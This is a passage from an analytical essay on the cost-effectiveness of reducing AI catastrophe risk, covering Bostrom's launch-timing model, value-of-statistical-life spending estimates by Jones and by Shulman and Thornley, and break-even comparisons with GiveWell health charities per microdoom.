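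In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. A critic concluded from this that if a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth taking for 1,400 years of life, then so is a deal that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% those 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, but a model based only on the average rates the two deals equally, because both give an average of 42 years.

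Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. The certain deal also leaves some people with far more life than others, while in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. He added that his later models include some of what the simple model ignores. The critic answered that those models still accept large risks, such as the 32% in the example above.

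The critic is right about the arithmetic, but the problem comes from adding up life-years, since one person who gains 1,360 years outweighs 33 people who each lose 40. If we count deaths averted instead, never launching AI means that everyone dies an ordinary death within about a century, whereas launching at a 97% risk means that, in expectation, 97% of people die at once and 3% avoid death for a very long time. Whether the benefit to those 3% makes up for the other deaths depends on how much worse it is to die now than in 40 years, which a count of lives doesn't measure.

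### A delay that never ends

Suppose the best plan for people alive today is to launch AI in three years. A year later, some of them will have died and new people will have been born, so the calculation has to be redone for everyone then alive. One reader worried that the answer would again be to wait three years, and that the launch would be postponed forever.

In Bostrom's basic model, recalculating the best wait every year doesn't postpone the launch forever, because the launch depends on how high the risk is, not on the date. If the best wait is three years and the risk falls as expected, a new calculation after one year gives a wait of two more years. Births make some difference because they keep the population's death rate near 0.7%, while the rate for people alive today rises as they age. In the example with a 20% starting risk, recalculating every year for whoever is then alive leads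 to a launch after the full 12 years, which is later than would be best for the people who made the first plan.

The delay could become endless if safety work stalls while the risk is high, or if the people in charge keep changing their minds. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water and balks each time. The people in charge might also always be young and healthy enough to wait a few more decades, since younger people may replace them as they age. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases, but worries more about it if a single company or an international body controls the launch.

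## What governments and economists would pay for the avoided deaths

Whether the aim is to delay AI or to make it safer, a government has to decide how much to spend on it. Economists usually approach this by turning the calculation around. They put a price on each expected death averted and work out the most that would be worth paying:

> justified spending = people counted × fall in each person's risk of dying × value of a statistical life

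The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain that researchers either ask people directly or look at what they do, such as their spending on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or the extra pay they want for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

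### A hundred thousand dollars per person

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI. He values an American life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The value can exceed a year's income because a person who dies loses the rest of their life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 per person is about 6% of GDP a year. For 330 million Americans, the total is $33 trillion.

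Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% probability of doom justifies action on a large economic scale.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. During the pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, Americans cut back on economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so he suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues estimated that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid all the pandemic's deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

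Jones concedes that the analogy has many limitations and that 4% may not have been the right amount to spend. One problem is that the 0.3% measures the deaths that happened despite the lost output, rather than the deaths that were avoided by accepting that loss. People who stayed at home also had good reason to think they were protecting themselves, while someone paying for AI safety knows much less about whether the money will help. Still, the pandemic showed that a rich country will accept a large economic loss when many lives are at stake.

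### When the money works badly

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole 1% risk. To allow for spending that removes only some of it, Jones uses this rule:

> spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years at the average American's $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum, but he has no measurement to support it and puts a question mark beside it in the equation.

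His full model includes diminishing returns. In the main version, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5% or a life is worth only $5 million, and to 10.2% if the danger is 20 years away.

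In Jones's model, the best amount to spend drops abruptly to zero when spending is assumed to be ineffective. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best amount is still more than 5% of GDP a year, but if money can remove only a tenth, it is zero. It is also zero if a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and the average was 8.1%. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones says that spending at least 1% of GDP "can be justified" in most cases, which is slightly more cautious than calling it optimal, as Jones did in the January 2025 version.

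The percentages in the January version are too high given their inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. But by Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the country would spend more than twice what it could gain. The cause seems to be that the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks, which makes each life count for ten times too much.

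The error can be checked without the model. A year's GDP is $85,000 per person. In the main version, spending that much lowers each person's risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Spending less gives a little more benefit per dollar, but even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of risk reduction. With the units corrected, the best amount to spend is zero in the main version and in the versions with a lower risk, a lower value per life or a later danger.

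That zero doesn't settle the matter either, because Jones's assumption about effectiveness is extremely pessimistic for small sums. It implies that the first billion dollars averts about 0.12 microdooms, while Cotra's estimate for Open Philanthropy's last dollar was 5 microdooms per billion, about 40 times as much. At Cotra's rate, saving an expected American life costs about $600,000 if everyone would otherwise die, far below $10 million. The correction also reduces the simpler 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, but that is still about $50 billion a year, some 50 times what philanthropists are spending on AI safety in 2026.

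### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley start with measures that the US government could fund over ten years against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The measures include vaccines against the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

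If such a catastrophe kills at least five ninths of humanity, and Americans are as exposed as everyone else, the package saves 181,500 expected American lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year roughly halves the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so counting only those people leaves $517 billion.

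Most of these choices are conservative. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points a better estimate. With that reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The case is weaker if the government values years of life the way health economists often do. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the original 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite for medical treatments, the benefits would be half the cost.

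The risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these are about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Ord's AI figure covers existential catastrophes, which need not kill most people, so using it as the chance of an event that kills 5 billion people probably overstates the risk of death.

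The $646 billion benefit depends on the cut of 0.1 points, not on any of these percentages. The 1.85% only makes a cut of that size seem possible. To defend the cut, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. Many readers will find that believable, but it is a judgment about the whole package, and Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the reduction comes from AI.

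AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the itemized estimates, which total about $320 billion. Pandemic measures account for roughly $300 billion and nuclear risk for up to $10 billion. The pandemic measures would pass a cost-benefit test even if they prevented only outbreaks as bad as Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such outbreak by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion, a little more than the measures cost each year. So someone could support the whole package even if they believed the AI part would achieve nothing.

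The same prices do show what the AI part would have to achieve to pay for itself:

> $10 billion ÷ $646 billion × 0.1 points = 0.0015 points

That is 15 chances in a million of averting the catastrophe, or 19 in a million if only Americans now alive count. If Ord's 10% is right, it means removing about one part in 700 of the decade's AI risk. At Cotra's last-dollar rate, $10 billion would avert 50 microdooms, more than enough if the catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people. There is no evidence for dividing the 0.1 points in proportion to Ord's three risks, which would credit AI with more than half of the reduction and make its $10 billion worth about $359 billion.

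### Prices based on lower risks

The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a similar calculation that doesn't depend on Ord. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* takes the superforecasters' median answers, values lives at $7 million and discounts at 3% a year. It then prices a relative cut of 1%. The results are in billions of dollars:

| Risk reduced by 1% | To the US, by 2050 | To the US, by 2100 | To the world, by 2050 |
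|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity | $8.4 | $5.9 | $216.9 |
| AI causes extinction | $3.4 | $10.5 | $89.1 |

The superforecasters thought the first event was almost three times as likely by 2100 as by 2050, but reducing its risk is worth less over the longer period. This is because the calculation assumes every death happens in the final year and discounts benefits at 3% a year, which leaves a benefit in 2100 with a tenth of its value and one in 2050 with more than two fifths. The 2050 figures also matter more for people alive today.

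The $8.4 billion comes to about $300 million a year over the 28 years from 2022. When the calculation was made, the natural comparison was Ord's estimate that the world had spent $10 million to $50 million on AI risk in 2020. Philanthropists now spend about $1 billion a year. If they kept that up for 28 years, the spending would have to remove a little over 3% of the risk to be worth its cost to Americans alone, or about 0.13% if every life in the world were valued at the American price. The tournament's AI experts gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. Using the experts' figure would raise the value of a 1% cut to about $58 billion for the United States.

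The figures for catastrophes are minimums, as are the death tolls they are based on. All the figures are only what governments and economists would pay for the avoided deaths. The calculation doesn't estimate how much it would cost to reduce AI risk by 1%.

### What must be true for a measure to pay

One response to this gap is to ask how large the unknown quantity would have to be. In October 2025, RAND published a report on what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. It appears to be the work that Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites as his own with David Frelinger. The cited work's subtitle ranges from industrial accidents and "9/11s" to extinction. Jackson and Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters as models for harmful AI incidents costing from millions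 of dollars to billions or more.

The simplest test of this kind is

> break-even yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ (damage × share of the damage prevented)

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a tenth of the damage from an incident. If the incident would do $100 billion in damage, the measure is worth its cost only if the incident has at least a 10% chance of happening each year. If the incident would kill 330 million Americans, the damage would be $3,300 trillion, valuing each death at $10 million. The measure would then be worth its cost if the yearly chance were above 3 in a million.

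The second threshold is so low that almost anyone who takes AI risk seriously would accept it, so the remaining dispute is over the assumed tenth. A measure that works well against ordinary accidents may do nothing against a hostile superintelligence. Jackson expects harmful but limited incidents to become common, and their costs could justify many precautions even without considering extinction. A government may be right to pay for those precautions, but if the incidents kill few people, the spending will do more for economic stability than for expected lives saved.

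### Whether money can buy the reduction

All these calculations can justify enormous spending because human lives are worth a great deal, but none of them shows that the spending would save anyone. Parson made the same objection to Posner.

Combining the price of a life with the logarithmic returns from the section on risk reduction per dollar makes the dependence explicit. The next dollar is worth spending until the field's total reaches

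> justified total = *k* × probability of catastrophe × fatality fraction × people counted × value of a statistical life

Wiblin's guess that an extra billion dollars would remove 1% of the risk implies a *k* of 0.28%. For a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million Americans, valuing each life at $10 million, the justified total spending is about $92 billion, roughly 30 times what the field has spent so far. If *k* is a hundred times smaller, the justified total is less than $1 billion, which is less than the field has already spent. Nobody has measured *k*, and it affects the result of this method exactly as much as the probability of catastrophe or the value placed on a life.

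One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year. With 3,000 people working on AI safety, that is more than $90 million per person. At $500,000 per employee, it would pay for 560,000 people, far more than the number of trained researchers available to hire. Much of the money could go to computing power, secure data centers or compensation for slower development, but each of those uses needs its own justification.

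Laws might achieve more than grants, since a government can require companies to take precautions. But in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American specialists over three rounds in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, and found limited optimism about whether they were feasible.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could improve estimates of how likely a disaster is and what it would cost. Estimating how much a given safety program lowers the risk would still be a separate and probably harder task.

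### A price 2,000 times higher than a charity's

Even if money can buy the reduction in risk, $10 million per life is a very high price. Health charities save a life for around $5,000, 2,000 times less. A program that saves lives at $5 million each would easily pass the American government's test, but the same money given to those charities would save a thousand times as many people.

One reader of the tournament-based calculation was ready to believe that someone could remove 1% of the world's catastrophic or extinction risk for less than $1 trillion, but was less sure about under $1 billion. The lower figure is roughly what that reduction is worth at a charity's cost per life saved. Valued the same way, a 1% cut in the risk of AI catastrophes alone by 2050 is worth about $155 million, down from $217 billion.

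In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), a forum discussion of Jones's paper, one commenter replied that Jones uses the government's standard value of a life and counts only Americans over the next 20 years because he is trying to persuade policymakers. A government that turns down AI safety work will probably spend the money on something else at home, such as safer roads or cleaner air, rather than on malaria charities abroad. Shulman and Thornley argue that their package saves American lives more cheaply than many regulations for purposes like these domestic ones.

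This is a good defense of using $10 million in a government budget. It doesn't apply to a donor, who can give to whichever cause saves the most people and has no reason to pay the government's price.

The gap between the two prices also narrows when we count everyone the package would protect, since only about 4% of them are Americans. The $400 billion package costs $2.2 million per expected American life saved. Worldwide, lowering the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million expected lives, at no more than $80,000 each. This is at most 16 times a charity's price, rather than 440 times. Other countries therefore have a reason to share the cost. Shulman and Thornley note that a $1 trillion measure with the same effect would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

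## The break-even point against health charities

A donor who wants to save as many living people as possible can compare AI safety work with the best health charities. If a charity saves a life for $5,000, AI safety work is better only if it saves one for less. That price also determines the break-even risk reduction, which is how much risk each dollar must remove for AI safety work to save as many lives per dollar as the charity.

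The figure for a health charity's cost per life saved usually comes from GiveWell. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists four programs, which mostly protect young children, and estimates the average cost per life saved with the money GiveWell directed to them from 2022 to 2024. The estimates are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for bed nets.

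These prices surprise many people, since a net costs about $6 and a season of malaria medicine about $7. But most children who get the medicine would have survived without it. GiveWell (2024) works through a grant in Nigeria for which $3,000 saves one life:

| Step | Result for $3,000 |
|---|---|
| Monthly courses of medicine, at $1.37 each | 2,189 |
| Children under five protected for a whole season, at 4.4 courses each | 498 |
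| Malaria deaths expected in a year without the medicine | 4.1 |
| Deaths that fall in the malaria season, 70% | 2.9 |
| Deaths that the medicine prevents, 46% of those | 1.3 |
| Lives saved after allowing for other funders | 1.0 |

The 4.1 deaths include some older children, because treating the youngest also slows the spread of malaria around them. The 46% comes from studies of the medicine, whereas nobody has measured what an AI safety grant achieves. The last step accounts for other funders responding to the donation by moving some of their own money from malaria medicine to other programs.

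Averting a death with this medicine costs about $2,000 to $7,000 depending on the place, according to GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024). Across all programs, $5,000 is a fair round figure. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects that money to save about 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 each. The true cost per life is somewhat lower, because part of the money went to programs that aren't mainly meant to prevent deaths.

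The health charities' cost per life saved will probably rise, which would make it easier for AI safety work to match their cost-effectiveness. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced the extra money on behalf of Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, and acknowledged that more funding lowers what each additional grant achieves.

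### About $40 million per microdoom

If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom saves 8,300 people alive today. The break-even price is what a health charity would charge to save as many:

> break-even price of a microdoom = 8,300 × fatality fraction × charity's cost per life

At $5,000 per life, the break-even price for averting a microdoom is $41.5 million. It is $29 million using the cheapest of the four programs and $46 million using the most expensive. If the catastrophe would kill half of humanity, averting a microdoom saves an expected 4,150 lives, and the $41.5 million figure falls to about $21 million.

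In other words, $1 billion of AI safety work has to avert 24 microdooms to match the charities, or 48 if half of humanity would survive. That is 0.0024 or 0.0048 percentage points. How hard this is depends on how much risk there is to remove:

| Forecast | Probability | Fatality fraction | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | 100% | 0.63% |
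| Tournament AI experts | 3% | 100% | 0.08% |
| Wiblin's assumption | 10% | 100% | 0.024% |
| Samotsvety, with Greenblatt's guess about deaths | 25% | 50% | 0.019% |

Wiblin's guess about the value of research, corrected for the field's growth since 2017, implies that the next $1 billion removes about 0.08% of the risk. Someone who accepts that guess should prefer AI safety to health charities only if they put the chance of extinction above 3%.

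All of this assumes the catastrophe comes soon. If it came after 2050, when perhaps 45% of the people alive today would still be living, the break-even price would fall to about $19 million.

### Grants that pass only if future people count

An earlier essay on "long-termism" and existential risk, quoted in *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, put the break-even price of averting one microdoom at $30 million, assuming this would save 7,000 lives and using a slightly lower cost per life. It argued that someone with $30 million could probably avert much more than one microdoom, so in practice it would rarely matter whether future people count.

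*Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* disputes this. One proposed fund aimed to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for $100 million to $1 billion, or $1 million to $10 million per microdoom. The $10 million figure is only three times better than the essay's $30 million, and such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three. The proposal also relied on measures such as refuges, which might save the species but would leave most people to die, so its cost per present life saved is higher than the $125 to $1,250 given by simple division.

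The same post estimates that AI safety spending saves a life for $375. It starts from an old guess by 80,000 Hours that $100 million a year could remove 1% of the risk, then assumes 30 years of spending and a 10% risk. The post's figure for health charities is $4,500 per life, 12 times as much, but it concludes that the two are roughly equally cost-effective because such estimates could be off by a factor of 10 or even 100. If later donations save 10 to 100 times fewer lives per dollar than the first billion dollars, as one commenter guessed, the $375 rises to between $3,750 and $37,500, and health charities save lives more cheaply over most of that range.

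Funders' thresholds fall on both sides of the break-even price. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* cites a median threshold of about 2.2 in ten trillion of risk reduction per dollar. That is $4.6 million per microdoom, or about $555 per present life, so any grant that meets this threshold is far more cost-effective than a health charity.

Open Philanthropy's "last dollar" spending averts 5 microdooms per $1 billion, short of the 24 needed to match the health charities. It costs about $24,000 per present life saved, which is nearly five times what the charities spend, or nearly ten times if half of humanity would survive an AI catastrophe.

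Suppose a grant averts a microdoom for $150 million. A foundation that values future generations would fund it, because the last dollar is spent at $200 million per microdoom. But the grant saves people alive today at about $18,000 each, so a donor who counts only them should buy malaria medicine instead. The last dollar would match the health charities only if an existential catastrophe meant the loss of about 40 billion lives, roughly five times the number of people now living. Hazem's figure of 90 billion is above that threshold.

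### Three lives for £10,000

The Oxford Prioritisation Project had already asked how much its £10,000 would have to reduce existential risk to do as much good as giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes the nets. According to Barry's comment on Lewis's post, the answer was 4 × 10⁻⁸ percent, or four chances in ten billion.

The arithmetic is correct. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, reducing the risk by four in ten billion saves three expected lives, at roughly £3,300 each. That was about $4,300 at the time, within the $3,000 to $7,000 that Wiblin gave for the same charity that year. In today's units, it is £25 million per microdoom. The percent sign in 4 × 10⁻⁸% is easy to overlook, and reading the figure as a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁸ would give 300 lives at £33 each.

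The break-even figure is an absolute reduction in risk, so it doesn't depend on the project's assumption of a 5% risk before 2100. If the risk is 5%, the required reduction is only 8 parts in a billion of that risk.

Barry calculated that £10,000 would buy a risk reduction of about 10⁻⁹ percent in Lewis's model, and thought this was consistent with risk reduction being close to global poverty work in value but not quite as good. That reduction is a fortieth of what the project's test requires, which is too small to count as close. Lewis did not expect risk reduction to beat the best health charities either, and argued only that its cost compares well with what rich countries pay for extra health care.

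### Years of life and other benefits

Counting lives rather than years of life favors AI safety, because the health charities mostly save small children. By Hazem's figures, saving a two-year-old adds about 58 years of life, compared with Lewis's estimate of 32.5 or Bostrom's of 40 for the average person alive today.

A saved child can still die young from other causes. In a 2007 post quoted in *On GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that only about 80% of children born in sub-Saharan Africa reached the age of five. But between the ages of 5 and 45, death rates there were fairly close to those in rich countries, apart from deaths from HIV, tuberculosis and childbirth. An average of 58 more years of life therefore seems plausible.

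A charity that saves 58 years of life for $5,000 spends about $86 per year of life. Averting a microdoom saves an expected 270,000 to 332,000 years, so counting years instead of lives lowers the break-even price from $41.5 million to between $23 million and $29 million. If only half of humanity would die, the price is $12 million to $14 million. This adjustment would almost disappear if AI gave everyone Bostrom's 1,400 years, since a toddler and a middle-aged adult would then gain about the same. People who don't judge how bad a death is by the years lost have less reason to make the adjustment.

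Rethink Priorities, a research organization, made a similar comparison in 2023 with hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. It estimated that a project averting about 20 microdooms per $1 billion would do two thirds as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, and one averting about 30 would do two and a half times as much. The unadjusted break-even of 24 falls between them, partly by luck, because two differences in Rethink's assumptions have opposite effects. Rethink counted everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, which makes preventing a catastrophe more valuable. But it also credited the foundation's bed nets with 19 years of healthy life per $1,000, while the figure used here, 58 years for $5,000, is fewer than 12 per $1,000.

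Rethink calls two causes "cost-competitive" if neither is ten times as good as the other. By that standard, AI safety is cost-competitive with health charities at any cost between about $4 million and $415 million per microdoom, so even Open Philanthropy's last dollar is cost-competitive. This is a sensible way to treat rough estimates, but it doesn't help a donor who has to choose between the two.

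Health charities also have benefits besides saving lives. GiveWell estimates that higher earnings later in life make up 20% to 35% of the modeled benefits of malaria medicine in Nigeria. If the rest comes from lives saved, including the earnings lowers the break-even price to between $27 million and $33 million. A fair comparison would also include the other benefits of AI safety work, such as preventing accidents that kill nobody, but no one has estimated those in comparable terms.

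Unlike most estimates for AI safety, GiveWell's figure already accounts for the reactions of other funders, which reduce the Nigerian grant's effect by about a quarter. If an AI safety donation lost a quarter of its effect in the same way, the work would have to avert a microdoom for about $31 million before this deduction to break even.

### Whether AI makes health donations less valuable

A child whom a charity saves may die a few years later in an AI catastrophe. If AI goes well, it might instead have cured malaria without the charity's help. Hazem allows for both possibilities by dividing the future into three scenarios:

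| Scenario | Probability | Share of the donation's value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives and goes well | 28.5% | 10% |
| AGI causes a catastrophe | 0.2% | 3% |
| No AGI yet | 71.3% | 100% |

The average of the shares, weighted by probability, is 74%, which raises the cost of saving a life from a nominal $4,000 to about $5,400. At a nominal $5,000 per life, the same discount would raise the cost to about $6,700 and the break-even price of a microdoom to $56 million.

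Several of these inputs are poorly supported. Hazem acknowledges making up the 10%, which is meant to account for the time AI's benefits take to reach poor countries. The 0.2% is the 28.7% chance of AGI multiplied by the 0.75% risk of catastrophe. Hazem wrongly credited both that risk and the timing of AGI to Samotsvety. The 3% follows from that timing, since a two-year-old who dies at four gains 2 years instead of 58.

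Correcting the risk figure from 0.75% to Samotsvety's 25% raises the chance of catastrophe to about 7%, but the total stays at 74% because the donation loses almost all its value in both AGI scenarios. The total is more sensitive to the invented assumption that 10% of the value remains when AI goes well. If half remained, the total would be 86%.

The percentage also depends on the date of the donation. The 74% matches Hazem's figure for a lump sum given midway through the student's career, around early 2031. For a gift at graduation in 2029, when AGI is less likely to have arrived, the published totals imply about 80%. A gift in 2026 should be discounted even less.

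For money spent before AGI arrives, the first scenario is also hard to defend. Malaria medicine prevents deaths in the season when children take it, and an AI that cures malaria two years later can't bring back a child who has died. The donation is redundant only if AI would have protected that child in time. If the child survives and AI then goes well, the child might gain far more than 58 years of life.

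The remaining danger is that AI kills the child anyway, which reduces the donation's value by at most the probability that it happens. A 10% chance that everyone dies within a few years therefore reduces the value by at most a tenth. That would raise the cost per life from $5,000 to about $5,600 and the break-even price from $41.5 million to $46 million, a smaller change than switching from vitamin A supplements to bed nets.

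## Why published results differ

Estimates of what a good health charity pays to save a life mostly fall between $2,000 and $7,000. For AI safety and similar work, estimates range from less than $10 to about $1 million. Part of this spread comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is and how much difference money can make. A large part comes from researchers using "the cost of saving a life" to mean different things.

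The table converts each estimate to dollars per life saved among the 8.3 billion people alive today. It includes two versions of a guess in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, a 2017 article that the charity has since revised. An asterisk marks a conversion that needs an added assumption.

| Estimate | Risk and period | Reduction and its cost | Share killed | People counted | Average or marginal | Cost per present life |
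|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry and Melchin, 2017 | All existential risks, 7% by 2050 | Half the risk for $5 billion | 100% | 7 billion | Average | $17 |
| Wiblin, 2017 | AI, 10% in 50 years | 1% of the risk for $1 billion | 100% | 8 billion | Average | $120 |
| 80,000 Hours, earlier version | All extinction risks, say 4% in a century | 1 point for $10 billion | 100% | 10 billion | Average | $120 |
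| 80,000 Hours, current version | The same, over 3% | 1 point for $100 billion | 100% | 10 billion | Average | $1,200 |
| Barry, 2018 | All existential risks, 7% by 2050 | 1 point for £5 billion | 100% | 9.8 billion | Average | $85* |
| Lewis, 2018, single inputs | All extinction risks, 0.01% in one year | 1% of the risk for $1 billion | 100% | 7.6 billion | Average | $120,000 |
| Lewis, 2018, published mean | The same, with ranges | The same, with ranges | 100% | 7.6 billion | Average | $270,000* |
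| Denkenberger and colleagues, 2021 | AI, probability not given with the result | Next dollar after $3 billion | Not given | Present generation | Marginal | $15–11,000* |
| Cotra, 2021 | All existential risks | 5 microdooms for $1 billion | Not given | Worlds, not people | Marginal, last dollar | $24,000* |
| Forum estimate, 2022 | AI, 10% in a century | 1% of the risk for $3 billion | 100% | 8 billion | Average | $360 |
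| Logarithmic career model, 2023 | AI, over 20%, no deadline | 49 microdooms per career | 100% | 8 billion | Marginal | $7–15* |
| Shulman and Thornley, 2023 | AI, pandemics and nuclear war, 1.85% in ten years | 0.1 points for $400 billion | 60% or more | Americans | Average | $80,000 at most |
| Jones, 2025 | AI, 1%, ten years from now | 0.12 microdooms for the first $1 billion | 100% | Americans | Marginal | $1 million* |
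| LessWrong writer, 2026, middle | AI, in ten years | 2.5 points for 12,500 years of work | 100% | Living and some future people | Average | $18–36* |
| LessWrong writer, 2026, low | AI, in 30 years | 0.01 points for 200,000 years of work | 100% | 8.3 billion | Average | $72,000–145,000* |
| Hazem, 2026 | AI, 0.75% in a century | 5% of the risk per doubling of effort | 100% | 90 billion | Marginal | $2,100–4,100* |

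Converting the career estimates requires a salary, here $300,000 to $600,000 a year, and the 2023 model also requires a career length, here ten years. The LessWrong conversions treat that writer's percentages as percentage points. Converting Cotra's figure to a cost per life requires assuming that an existential catastrophe kills everyone, and converting Jones's requires assuming that the rest of the world is as exposed as the United States. The other conversions require smaller assumptions: an exchange rate of $1.40 to the pound for Barry, 32.5 years per life for Lewis's mean, and a 2021 population of 7.9 billion for Denkenberger and colleagues.

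Nearly every author assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, so the assumed share of people killed explains almost none of the spread in results. A reader who expects half of humanity to survive would need to double most of the figures.

The choice of charity for comparison doesn't explain much of the difference either. Authors who compare AI safety with health charities have used figures between $900 and $7,500 per life saved. GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 lives, or one for every $4,300.

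The table omits funders' thresholds because they are prices funders would accept, not estimates of what the work achieves. The median threshold in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* converts to $555 per present life. As one forum reader pointed out about a similar figure, proposing that GiveWell fund anything that saves a life for $500 doesn't show that any such charity exists.

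### From $132,000 to $125

With the populations they used, Lewis's single inputs give $132,000 per life and Wiblin's give $125, although both assume that $1 billion removes 1% of a risk. Three changes turn Lewis's result into Wiblin's:

| Inputs | Risk the money acts on | Risk removed | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's | 0.01% | 1 in a million | 7,600 | $132,000 |
| Benefit lasts the whole century, not one year | 1% | 100 in a million | 760,000 | $1,320 |
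| Total risk is 10%, not 1% | 10% | 1,000 in a million | 7.6 million | $132 |
| 8 billion people, not 7.6 billion | 10% | 1,000 in a million | 8 million | $125 |

The estimates differ most in how long the benefit lasts. Lewis's project costs $1 billion every year, or $100 billion for the century, while Wiblin assumes a single payment. In Lewis's estimate, each $1 billion lowers the risk for only one year. One reader of the post needed several exchanges to establish this.

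Wiblin's 10% risk over 50 years is about 0.2% a year, which is 20 times Lewis's 0.01%, and Wiblin's benefit lasts 50 times as long. Multiplying 20 by 50 gives the same thousandfold gap as multiplying 10 by 100.

The tenfold difference in total risk is a disagreement about facts. The gap on AI risk is even larger, because Wiblin's 10% is for AI alone, while Lewis's 1% covers every cause of extinction. The difference in duration may not be a disagreement, since the two prices could be for different kinds of work.

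### Percentages with something missing

The 2022 forum estimate relies on a guess by 80,000 Hours that spending $100 million a year would achieve a 1% cut in AI risk. 80,000 Hours didn't specify how many years the spending would last. The forum writer assumed 30 years, which gives $360 per life saved, counting only people alive today. One year of spending would give $12 per life, and a century would give $1,200.

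It was also unclear whether the 1% was relative or absolute. The writer chose relative, which seemed more reasonable. If the guess meant one percentage point, each of those costs would be a tenth as large, and the same sentence could be read as implying anything from $1.20 to $1,200 per life.

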